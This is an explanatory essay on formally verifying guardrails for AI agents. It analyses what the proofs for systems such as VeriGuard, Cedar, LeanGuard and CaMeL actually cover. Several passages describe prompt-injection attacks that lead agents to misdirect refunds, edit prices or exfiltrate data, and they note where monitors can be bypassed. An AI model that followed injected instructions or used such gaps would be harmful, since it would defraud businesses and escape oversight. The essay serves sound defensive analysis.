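# What formal verification of guardrails for AI agents requires

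## What a guardrail is and what it means to prove something about one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, selects actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents answer mail, change bookings and pay out money. A guardrail is any mechanism outside the agent's reasoning that blocks or changes its unsafe actions or outputs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property, with a computer finding or checking the proof.

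Researchers have been combining guardrails with formal verification since at least 2024, when *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* proposed imposing hard constraints on an agent's actions instead of detecting attacks on a best-effort basis. The idea has since reached products. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a framework for proving properties of access rules, including rules that AI agents write, and NVIDIA offers a "policy prover" alongside its sandbox for agents. Several research groups have gone further and published guardrails with proofs about the decision code itself.

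### How an agent acts, and how text can steer it

A language model produces only text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of operations, or tools, each with a name and a fixed form for its inputs. In the loop that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the application sends the language model the conversation and the list. The language model returns a tool call, a structured request that names one of the operations and fills in its arguments. The application's code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the loop repeats until the language model stops making tool calls. The language model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software always handles the request before it takes effect, and a guardrail can be added at that point.

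The weak point of the loop is the result that comes back. An email or a customer's note enters the same stream of text as the developer's instructions, and whoever wrote it may have included their own instructions, an attack called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Web developers can prevent a similar attack on databases, SQL injection, by passing input in a way that makes it impossible for the database to read it as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they only predict what comes next from the text so far. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. A designer should therefore assume that an attacker who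 reaches the language model can do whatever its tools can do.

Early injections were blunt commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the effective ones now look more like a confidence trick. It describes a 2025 email, disguised as office correspondence about a restructuring, whose instructions ChatGPT followed in 50% of tests. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example set in a shop, where a note hidden in a tool's output leads the agent to put the price difference of an exchange on the attacker's gift card without asking the customer.

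### Guardrails that judge and guardrails that apply rules

One family of guardrails tries to detect attacks or harmful actions. A classifier labels the agent's inputs as attacks or harmless text, or a second language model judges each action the agent proposes. *Tether* (2026), which presents a guardrail for command-line agents, notes that many production systems use a second language model in this way. Such a judge can consider things that no written rule covers, but persuasive text can mislead it as well as the agent. OpenAI finds that input classifiers usually miss fully developed injections, because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Judges also flag legitimate actions. Sankar and colleagues audited 88 customer-service episodes that their language-model judge had flagged and found 18 cases in which the agent had correctly switched on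 mobile roaming because the phone line was abroad.

The other family consists of gates, which allow or deny each tool call by fixed rules, without asking a language model. The same call in the same circumstances therefore gets the same answer, however clever the text behind it. The rules are the gate's policy, whether written in ordinary language or a formal one. *ConfGuard* (2026), a gate for agents that plan machinery maintenance, calls a deterministic policy outside the language model the dominant pattern of defence. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the language model's plan cannot be trusted, so it cannot be relied on to enforce its own limits. This is a company's account of its own product, but the reasoning holds generally.

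Gates differ in what their rules check. AWS's rules check the arguments of the call and the identity of the user. CaMeL, a research system, tracks where each value came from and which tools may receive it. ConfGuard checks whether a value is physically plausible for the particular machine. Tether monitors the requests that a command makes to the operating system, because the command's wording is a poor guide to its effects.

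A gate stops only what its rules forbid. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a monitor that rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records and, in 1,350 sandbox trials, let the agent remove no file outside the permitted scope. In 31 of 42 other trials, which misused the agent's legitimate authority, the agent deleted files inside the scope, which the monitor's rules allowed. A gate on tool calls also doesn't check what the agent says. In the customer-service and travel episodes that Sankar and colleagues ran, attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the gate, against 41.0% without it. There is therefore a case for running a classifier as well, but the gate is the part to prove something about, because its rules are exact.

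### The reference monitor

The design is much older than language models. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who runs hostile programs. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position, because it holds valid credentials while somebody else chooses its actions.

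Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it, with no way round.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

He then showed how the Honeywell 635 computer failed them. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but the machine suspended that check while most of its operating system was running, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would break the third, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions.

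All three carry over to agents. The second is now usually called complete mediation, which means that no consequential action can avoid the guardrail. It is easy to lose. For example, Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the result normally reaches the language model before the application sees anything, so a gate in the application's code acts too late to block those calls. Resistance to tampering depends on what else the agent can access. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a gate that uses an ordinary Python mechanism to keep the agent away from the policy, but they say this does not stop arbitrary Python code running in the same process. Gates do best on size. Sankar and colleagues' policies for three customer-service domains govern 43 tools in 583 lines.

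### A gate for refunds

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent with a tool refund(order, amount). The shop's written policy says that a customer may never get back more than they paid. Order 17 cost $80. OpenAI uses refunds as an example too, and expects that customers will sometimes deceive whoever handles them, human or AI, which is why a deterministic limit should stand behind the agent. The shop's gate, with all amounts in whole dollars, looks like this:

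```
state:  paid[order]       what the customer paid, from the shop's records
        refunded[order]   refunds allowed so far, starting at 0

on refund(order, amount):
    if order not in paid:                       deny
    if amount <= 0:                             deny
    if refunded[order] + amount > paid[order]:  deny
    refunded[order] = refunded[order] + amount
    allow
```

The language model supplies only the order number and the amount, so it cannot influence the figure the gate uses for what the customer paid. The gate also updates its running total before the payment goes out, as Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues do for their usage limits. If the payment then fails, the customer may get too little, but never too much.

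A trace is a finite sequence of actions and the states they lead to. In one trace for order 17, the agent asks for a $50 refund and the gate allows it, bringing the total to $50. The agent asks for $50 again, and the gate denies the call because the total would reach $100, which is over the $80 limit. The agent then asks for $30. The gate allows it, bringing the total to $80, and denies every later refund on the order.

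AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that lets one named user make refunds of less than $500 through a refund tool. Because the rule applies to each call separately, it would allow ten refunds of $400 on the same order. Cedar, the language the rule is written in, deliberately omits loops and stored state to keep policies quick to evaluate and easy to analyse. To enforce the shop's policy in Cedar, the surrounding software would have to keep the running total and pass it to the rule with each call.

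### Specification, formal model, theorem and proof

Anderson put little weight on testing a system by attacking it. The teams hired to break into computers in his day had always succeeded, and he argued that a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. He asked for a proof that the system's formal model is secure and a demonstration that the real system matches the model.

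A formal model is a mathematical description of a system, and one proves theorems about this description. For the refund gate, it consists of the two tables, their starting values, and a function that takes a state and a call and returns a decision and a new state. The formal model includes the agent only as a source of calls, in any order and with any arguments, so a theorem about the gate can hold whatever the language model does.

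The specification is the formal statement of what the guardrail is supposed to guarantee. Write R(t, o) for the sum of the amounts in all refund calls on order o that the gate allowed during trace t. The specification is then:

for every trace t and every order o, R(t, o) ≤ paid[o].

The property covers only payments that must not happen, because a gate can block a refund but cannot make the agent pay one that is due.

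A theorem is a statement with a proof, which is a chain of logical steps from definitions and axioms to the statement. The proof here is by induction on the length of the trace. At the start the gate has allowed nothing, so R and refunded[o] are both 0, which is at most paid[o] because no price is below 0. Suppose that after some number of calls, refunded[o] equals R and is at most paid[o] for every order. If the gate denies the next call, nothing changes. If it allows the call, it has checked that refunded[o] plus the amount of the call is at most paid[o], and both R and refunded[o] grow by that amount. The claim therefore holds after the next call in either case, and by induction it holds after any number of calls.

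### Three kinds of tool

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers check whether a formula can be true. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett and Tinelli define the problem as whether some assignment of values satisfies a logical formula, given a background theory such as arithmetic. To check the gate, one has the solver search for a counterexample, meaning numbers for which refunded is at most paid, the gate allows the call, and refunded plus amount is greater than paid. The solver determines that none exist, and this result covers all whole numbers, whereas a test covers only the numbers tried. If the programmer had compared only the amount with the price, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as paid 80, refunded 50, amount 50. On harder formulas, a solver may stop without an answer. AWS uses this kind of analysis to catch mistakes in policies, such as a refund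 rule that can never allow anything because it requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers.

A model checker explores the states that a formal model can reach and looks for one that breaks the specification. With whole-dollar refunds of 1 to 80 on order 17, the running total can take 81 values, and the checker can try all 80 possible calls from each of them, for 6,480 steps in all. When it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led to it, called a trace. For the faulty gate that compares only the amount with the price, a refund of $80 followed by one of $1 is enough to cause a violation. The guarantee covers only what the checker searched. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues use a bounded search to look for forbidden sequences of calls. They also look for useful sequences, because a policy that rejects everything would be safe but would also block useful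 work. They then replay the sequences they find on the actual tools.

A proof assistant checks proofs that a person or an AI has written, and can help find them. Lean, the one that most of the guardrails here use, is also a programming language. The author defines the gate in Lean, states the theorem, and either writes out the induction or lets automated routines fill in steps. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text, explains that a poor proof search or a bug in the automation can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof. Unlike the bounded search, the result covers every order, every price and traces of every length. Because Lean definitions can run as programs, Sankar and colleagues can prove theorems about the same code that makes the decisions.

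### What a checked proof establishes

When Lean accepts the refund theorem, it has established that the theorem follows from the given definitions and axioms, which are statements Lean takes without proof. Lean has three axioms of its own, and authors can add more. *Axioms* in the Lean Language Reference warns that false or contradictory axioms undermine any proof that relies on them. It also notes that Lean records which axioms each proof depends on. Inspecting that record is one of several ways to look for gaps in a proof file.

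Lean can show that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference. For example, the refund gate's second check rejects amounts of zero or less, but the induction above never used it. Without that check, the theorem would still be true and Lean would still accept the proof. Yet the agent could then request a refund of −$80, which a payment service might ignore, followed by one of $160. The gate would add these up to $80, the price of the order, and the customer would have $160. The theorem is about the sum of the amounts in the calls, but the shop cares about the money that leaves its account.

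AWS's refund example contains a similar but smaller error. The written requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule allows only amounts below $500, so it rejects a refund of exactly $500. The error makes the rule too strict, so a proof that no refund exceeds $500 would succeed without revealing it.

A proof about a formal model also does not by itself cover the software and data around it. Sankar and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the facts that reach the gate faithfully reflect the real state of the shop and every consequential tool call passes through the gate. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues list what they trust without proof, including the Lean compiler and the Python code that translates policies. These are part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The shop's order records are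 also part of it. If they wrongly list order 17 at $800, the gate will let the agent refund $800 without violating the theorem.

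## How to find out what a published claim proves

Developers of guardrails use phrases such as "formally verified" and "provably secure" for very different results. To compare them, set the abstract aside, find the theorem, and restate the claim in this form:

for every behaviour of X, if assumptions A hold, artefact M has property P.

X is whatever need not be trusted for the guarantee to hold, usually the agent's language model and anyone who can add text to its input. M is what the theorem describes, which may be a single formula, a function, a formal model or a running program. For the refund gate, the restated claim is that for every sequence of refund calls the agent makes, if no price is below zero, the gate's formal model never allows the refunds on an order to total more than the order's price.

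If the statement is about the money that leaves the shop's account, M must be the whole refund system, and A must also include correct order records, a payment service that pays exactly the amount in each allowed call, and complete mediation.

### Proved, assumed, tested or only asserted

The theorem may be a numbered statement in a paper, a line in a Lean file, or a set of conditions attached to a function. If a company announcement omits it, the reader has to look in the documentation or the code. The reader then marks each part of the restated claim as proved, assumed, tested or only asserted. The shop has proved the limit on allowed refunds and assumes that its order records are correct. If its engineers send a thousand refunds through the payment service and compare the amounts, they have tested that part of the claim. If the shop promises on its website that nobody can ever receive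 too much, and nothing else supports the promise, it has only asserted it.

A claim described as "proved" needs a further check, because some proofs exist only on paper. An appendix to *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting the stored memory of agents, is a good example of how to report this. It separates what Lean checked, an integrity theorem for a single-user version of the system, from what Lean did not check, which includes the multi-party protocol and the probability bounds.

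*Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the controls that are supposed to halt an agent, verified a small piece of decision logic, then compared the running code with the formal model on 12 million operations and found no difference. When n random trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is one in four million. The paper does not call the test result a proof. The bound applies to inputs drawn the way the test program draws them, and an attacker would choose different ones.

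Sometimes "proof" means evidence that a guardrail ran, rather than a mathematical proof about its behavior. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), secure hardware signs a record showing that a known guardrail program ran before the agent's response went out. The user can check the signature without seeing the developer's private agent. This catches a developer who advertises a guardrail and doesn't run it, but a useless guardrail would also get a valid signature.

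### Five things a theorem can be about

In work on guardrails, M is usually one of these:

- One proposed action. This particular call meets the rules. With $50 already refunded on order 17, a refund of $30 is within the limit because 50 + 30 ≤ 80.
- A policy function. For every input, the function's answer satisfies a stated contract, for example that it returns "allow" only if refunded + amount ≤ paid.
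- A whole policy. Over every trace, the calls that the policy allows preserve some property, such as the limit on total refunds.
- The decision procedure. The program that evaluates policies gives the answer that an independent mathematical definition of the policy language prescribes, whatever the policy.
- The deployed system. The software that actually runs, with its data sources and connections, behaves as specified.

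A proof about one action doesn't show that the function deciding on actions is correct. The faulty gate that compares only the amount with the price would also correctly allow the $30 refund, but it fails on other inputs, such as an $80 refund after a $50 one.

A correct function doesn't make the whole policy safe. Suppose a function that checks payments against an $80 limit meets its contract for every input, but the code around it doesn't update the running total. The agent requests $50 twice. Both times, the function receives a total of 0 and correctly approves the payment because 0 + 50 ≤ 80. The customer gets $100 in all. A theorem over traces rules this out, because its formal model includes how the total changes after each call.

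A theorem about one policy also doesn't show that the evaluator handles every policy correctly. For example, the evaluator might mishandle rules about dates. The refund policy's property still holds because the policy has no such rules, but if the shop later forbids refunds more than 30 days after purchase, the gate may let them through. Conversely, a correct evaluator doesn't guarantee that a policy has the intended property. It would apply AWS's per-call refund limit exactly as written, but that limit doesn't cap the total refunded over several calls.

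Finally, a system can fail even if its decision procedure is correct. The database may supply an outdated total, or a second tool may issue store credit without going through the gate.

These distinctions also help with company claims. AWS says its policy product for agents uses Lean to prove "the correctness of the policy language", according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. That claim is about Cedar, the policy language, not any customer's rules or agent. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* gives one of the theorems, which is that Cedar always denies a request if any "forbid" rule applies to it. The theorem holds for every set of Cedar policies, even one that is missing an important "forbid" rule.

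### VeriGuard: a proof about a policy function

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a security request in ordinary language, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with the conditions the function must satisfy. The system looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them, or settles them itself if no user is available. It then generates and runs tests. Finally, Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function satisfies its conditions. If the attempt fails, the language model uses the error report to revise its work, and the process repeats until a proof succeeds or the system reaches a set number of attempts.

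The theorem has a standard form called a Hoare triple, {C_pre} p {C_post}. If the precondition C_pre is true when the program p starts, the postcondition C_post is true when it finishes. For a function that decides on refunds, the triple could be:

{paid ≥ 0 and refunded ≥ 0}
p(paid, refunded, amount)
{if p returned "allow", then refunded + amount ≤ paid}

The triple does not specify where the numbers come from. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), whose rival system *NOMOS* checks its rules without a prover, report that VeriGuard uses a language model to map the agent's data onto the policy's arguments at each check. Miculicich and colleagues confirm that, at run time, a language model reads the agent's input, output and any available context, and fills in the arguments that the verified function expects. They chose this design because agent data is often unstructured and fixed extraction code would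 make the system less flexible.

The verified function relies on values that a language model extracts from the conversation, and misleading text can cause the model to extract the wrong ones. For example, if a note in the conversation causes the model to record the price of order 17 as $800 instead of $80, the function receives paid = 800 and allows a refund of $500, as its contract permits. The shop loses $420 even though the Hoare triple is still true.

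In the template, VeriGuard's claim is that for every behaviour of the agent, if the generated conditions express what the user wanted, the language model extracts the right arguments, and the system acts on every denial, then no action that breaks the user's rules goes ahead. Nagini's proof covers the step from arguments to decision. The three "if" clauses are assumptions, which tests can support but not prove. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge the first assumption and say the user must check the generated conditions by hand.

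They tested the system on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark with four kinds of attack, including prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's memory. For comparison they built a simpler guardrail that receives the same information and asks a language model directly whether the action complies. Both guardrails reduced attack success to 0% with all four language models. They differed in how often the agent still completed its task:

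| Language model | Attack success, no defence | Task success, language-model judge | Task success, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard's advantage on this benchmark is that it interferes less with legitimate work. Its 0% attack success rate isn't evidence that the proof helps, because a judge with no proof also reached 0%. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached 0% before they added formal verification. Verification might still stop attacks that the benchmark doesn't include, but these results don't show that benefit.

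Another experiment shows how much the success rate of attacks depends on the code around the function. Miculicich and colleagues tried several ways of responding to a denial. When the system only told the agent about the violation and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded on average, because the agent could go ahead anyway. When the system also blocked the offending tool call, the figure went back to zero. The Hoare triple is the same in both cases, so a proof of it doesn't show whether the system blocks the call.

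VeriGuard classified every request correctly on a benchmark of access to hospital databases. On a benchmark of safety rules for web agents, the version using GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it flagged were permitted. Both kinds of error can occur even with a valid proof, because the conditions or the extracted arguments may have been wrong. Some policies may also have reached the limit on attempts without a proof, and the result tables don't show what share passed verification.

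VeriGuard offers at most a machine-checked guarantee that generated code meets generated conditions, and good test evidence that such code stops known attacks with less disruption than a judge. This is useful, but it falls short of the "formal safety guarantees for LLM-based agents" in the abstract.

### The Lean-Agent Protocol: a proof about one action

The Lean-Agent Protocol, proposed in April 2026, is a design for guarding AI agents in financial firms. Sankar and colleagues cite it as earlier work applying Lean to agents. Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system for formal proofs, translates a firm's policies into Lean. Every action the agent proposes becomes a conjecture, and the action goes ahead only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof that it satisfies the policy. The designers claim certainty of compliance at microsecond latency. They also claim that the design directly satisfies several US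 requirements, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, on brokers' access to markets, and a 2011 bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) on banks' use of quantitative models.

In the template, the claim is that every action the agent proposes complies with the regulations if the Lean policy captures what they require, the translation of the action is faithful, and nothing executes without an accepted proof. The kernel establishes only that the translated action satisfies the translated policy. For simple rules, this amounts to very little. For example, the conjecture for a $30 refund is 50 + 30 ≤ 80, which an ordinary gate can check with one comparison. The kernel is more useful when a rule needs a long proof, because nobody then has to trust the AI system that found it.

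The designers recognise that translation is a weak point. In their threat model, an attacker gets Aristotle to map a restricted action to the Lean symbol for a permitted one, and the kernel then accepts a valid proof and authorises the restricted action. They propose using a fixed table to link financial terms to Lean symbols and stripping out untrusted text before translation. They would also run the agent's tools and the verifier in a sandbox built on WebAssembly, a format for running programs in isolation, and they argue that this would neutralise even an attacker who got past the translation. The sandbox would help against code that tries to take over the computer, but a trade order has to leave the sandbox to be carried out, so a mistranslated order with a valid proof would still reach the market.

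The promise of certainty therefore depends on how often the translation fails. The designers leave measuring this to the first phase of their roadmap, so the claim is still untested. In that phase, Lean would judge logged actions after the fact, and the firm would compare the results with human compliance reviews.

The designers put the latency at about 5 microseconds per verification and cite AWS's article on Cedar. In that article, 5 microseconds is the average time Lean takes to run the formal model of Cedar on one test input, without checking any proofs. Checking all of Cedar's proofs and compiling the formal models took 185 seconds. Elsewhere in the roadmap the designers aim for less than a millisecond, which is more plausible. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.44 milliseconds for the formal part of its check, which uses an SMT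 solver. Sankar and colleagues needed a median of 2 milliseconds per denied call to search for a corrected version and prove that the policy allows it. None of these figures includes the time an AI system would need to translate an action into Lean.

The legal claims go beyond what a theorem about one action could show. According to the SEC, Rule 15c3-5 requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to keep out non-compliant orders. It also requires the broker to restrict who can use its trading technology and to ensure that surveillance staff get immediate reports of executed trades. With some exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these controls. A proof about individual orders could be one part of such a system.

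Lean blocks an action when it receives no valid proof, which may mean that the action breaks a rule or only that the search for a proof failed. To meet the requirement to explain decisions to customers, the designers would have a language model turn Lean's error message into a plain-language notice, but that notice could cite a violation that never happened.

US bank regulators replaced the OCC bulletin on April 17, 2026, the month the proposal appeared. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the bulletin among the documents they rescinded. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

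The design is still reasonable. If people had reviewed the Lean policy and the translation worked, every executed action would come with a proof that an auditor could check again years later, which an ordinary log doesn't provide.

### What the theorems of seven systems are about

Theorems about a deployed system are rare, and *Stop Means Stop* explicitly does not claim one. The closest example comes from outside the field of agents. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how AWS rebuilt the engine that decides on access to its customers' data. Engineers wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and compiled the result to readable Java. They relied on testing rather than proof to check that the specification matched the existing system's behavior, comparing the two on 10¹⁵ samples from live use before switching over.

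| System | Theorem is about | What the proof covers | What remains assumed or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean-Agent Protocol | One proposed action | The translated action satisfies the translated rules | Assumed: both translations are faithful and no action avoids the check |
| VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues) | A policy function | Generated code meets its generated contract | Assumed: the contract matches the user's intent and a language model supplies the right arguments |
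| *Tether* | A whole policy | Chosen security properties hold over traces of any length | Tested: the translation of real commands into the formal model's actions |
| *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu and colleagues) | A whole policy, with the general argument on paper | No allowed action leads to a state that breaks the rules | Assumed: the formal version of each action is faithful and the agent cannot avoid the check |
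| LeanGuard (Sankar and colleagues) | The decision procedure | The evaluator matches an independent definition of the policy language | Assumed: the adapter reports the true state and every consequential call passes through the gate |
| Cedar (AWS) | The policy language | In the formal model, an applicable "forbid" rule always wins | Tested: the production code, written in Rust, agrees with the formal model |
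| AWS authorization engine (*Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*) | The engine's code, the nearest to a deployed system | The Dafny code meets its specification | Tested: the specification matches the behaviour of the live system |

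## Writing the threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, controls and knows, and what the designer assumes the attacker cannot do. It defines most of the restated claim from the previous section: whose behaviour X includes, which assumptions A contains, and what property P protects.

The formal model then has to include every power the attacker has. Suppose the shop gives its agent a second tool, correct_price(order, price), for fixing mistakes in the order records. An injected note leads the agent to set the price of order 17 to $800 and then refund $800. The gate allows the refund because it doesn't exceed the recorded price. The refund theorem is still true and Lean still accepts its proof, but the proof doesn't cover this attack because, in the formal model, prices never change and refund is the only call.

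### What to protect, and from whom

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) set out a threat model that they call standard in prompt injection research in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Under this model, a defense must protect the integrity of consequential actions, such as payments and sent messages, and the confidentiality of data the agent can reach. The designer's list of what to protect becomes the property P. The refund theorem covers only payments, so a gate that satisfies it may still let the agent disclose another customer's address. Protecting the address would require another theorem, whose formal model includes the tools that read data.

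The attacker may be a malicious user, somebody who plants text for the agent to read, or the language model itself. Wu and colleagues assume the worst about the language model. In their threat model it is a fully compromised adversary that knows all the rules, splits a forbidden goal into harmless-looking steps and tries to rewrite the rules. This may sound excessive for a shop, but it makes the theorem simpler. The safety theorem in *Tether* has this form, where Π is the policy and S₀ the starting state:

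for every finite sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ, running the sequence under Π from S₀ does not end in a bad state.

The formula represents an untrusted agent only through the phrase "for every finite sequence of actions". It has no term for the language model, the user or the injected text. The formula also covers anyone who can do harm only by influencing the agent, because whatever they get the agent to do is one of those sequences.

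However, users can often influence the facts that a guardrail relies on. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE. Some of its rules for an airline agent depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling, which FORGE takes from the conversation. A customer who lies about the reason can get past such a rule without misleading the agent. Sankar and colleagues are stricter about confirmations, which count only once and only for the exact action and state of the records that the customer saw. In a theorem, any fact that the attacker can influence should be an input that may take any value.

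In threat models for prompt injection, what the user types is usually trusted, but an honest user may paste in a document that somebody else wrote, and that document could contain an injection.

### What the attacker controls and knows

In Narisetty and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls at least one source of untrusted text, which may be a web page, a tool result, a file, another agent's output or the agent's saved memory. The attacker knows how the system works, including its defences, and adapts attacks to it, but doesn't control the language model's weights or the layer that enforces the policy.

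A theorem about all sequences usually holds even if the attacker knows the design, because it already covers any sequence the attacker could choose. The exception is a design that relies on a secret. For example, if the gate allowed large refunds only with a manager's code, the theorem would have to exclude sequences in which the attacker uses the code and assume that the code stays secret.

Repeated attempts also don't help an attacker get past a gate whose proof covers traces of any length, because a hundred attempts are just a longer trace. Repetition can still work against the model. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where the success rate of prompt injection rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

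Timing needs attention because simultaneous calls can exceed the refund limit. Suppose two chats about order 17 run at once, and in each the agent requests a $50 refund. The gate handles each call in two steps: it reads the total and checks the limit, then it writes the new total and allows the payment. The two calls' steps can run in six orders. In two of these, one call finishes before the other starts, and the gate denies the later one. In the other four, both calls read a total of 0 before either writes, so the gate allows both and the customer gets $100.

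The refund theorem doesn't rule this out, because its formal model treats each call as a single step. The designer can split that step into a check and an update, then try to prove the property for every interleaving. For this gate, the proof attempt would fail and expose the flaw. The usual fix is a database lock that makes the check and the update a single step, but the shop must then trust the lock too.

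### Every way that harm can leave

An agent can do harm through more than its obvious tools:

- Tool calls, including tools that seem to have nothing to do with the protected asset, such as correct_price.
- Reply text. The agent may give false advice or promise money, which a gate on tool calls doesn't check.
- Files and saved memory. In an example from *Tether*, uploading a status report is safe until the agent copies a confidential inventory into it. The same upload command then leaks the inventory. Memory can also carry data between people, as in OpenClaw, a personal agent that can serve several people from one shared memory.
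- Network connections outside the tools. Palumbo and colleagues intercept two common Python libraries for web requests, but code that opens a raw network connection bypasses their monitor.
- Background processes. Tether traces a command only until its foreground part ends, so a policy may have to forbid processes that keep running afterwards.
- Other agents, which may have tools that this one lacks.

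Each channel has to appear in the theorem, either as a kind of action in the formal model or as an assumption that no harm occurs through it. If a channel appears in neither place, the theorem may be true even though harm occurs through that channel.

### What to trust and what to exclude

A component belongs to the trusted computing base if it has no proof of its own and its worst possible output could make the protected property fail. For refunds, this includes the database that stores the running totals, because if a restart resets them to 0, a customer who has already had a full refund can get another.

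Published lists of trusted components are hard to compare. For FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues list the code that intercepts actions, the code that tracks what influenced them, and the monitor that evaluates the policy. Tether's list is longer and starts with the operating system's kernel. FORGE also runs on an operating system, so its shorter list doesn't mean that less can go wrong.

Designers easily overlook the code that labels data as trusted or untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues cite FIDES, a research system that treats unlabelled data as trusted, so one forgotten label can remove the protection without anyone noticing. If the system treated unlabelled data as untrusted, the same mistake would block legitimate work and someone would report it.

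The agent must also be unable to change the trusted components. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee excludes policies that let an agent alter the policy itself or the monitor's process. The correct_price tool breaks the same principle because it lets the agent edit the records the gate relies on.

The remaining attacks are those the designer decides not to cover. Wu and colleagues exclude physical tampering and side channels, which leak information through indirect signs such as timing. Tether excludes kernel exploits and escapes from its sandbox. An exclusion can be reasonable, but the threat model should include the reason for it and what deals with the attack instead. For example, a threat model that excludes sandbox escapes could specify that the agent has no tool that runs code, so that readers have something to check.

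### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program that specifies which tools to call and when. The quarantined model processes untrusted data, for example to summarise an email, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

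*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs, but cannot add a branch.

Suppose a shop employee asks a CaMeL agent to refund the order that a customer complains about in an email. The plan is to read the email, have the quarantined language model extract the order number and amount, and call refund. Text hidden in the email cannot add a step that sends out the customer list, but it can change the order number or the amount, because those values come from the email. Only a policy on the refund tool can prevent this, because control-flow integrity allows it. The shop's limit would stop a refund above the price, but not a refund within the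 limit on the wrong order.

The guarantee also assumes the user's instruction is trusted. If customers talk to the agent directly, they are the users, and the plan follows whatever a dishonest customer asks for.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harm in the text of a reply, since an agent can give a false summary without making an extra tool call. Nor does it cover some leaks of private data. If a plan sends a second email only when somebody's salary exceeds a threshold, anyone who sees the emails learns something about the salary, though neither email mentions it. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated such side channels against their own system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the restricted Python used for plans keeps features, such as control flow through exceptions, that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

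CaMeL does well within its threat model. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attacks against it succeeded.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to teams of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three, each protected by CaMeL but without data policies. A coordinator had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent followed their plans, but the coordinator's request to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its plan included a step that emailed the data to an outside address.

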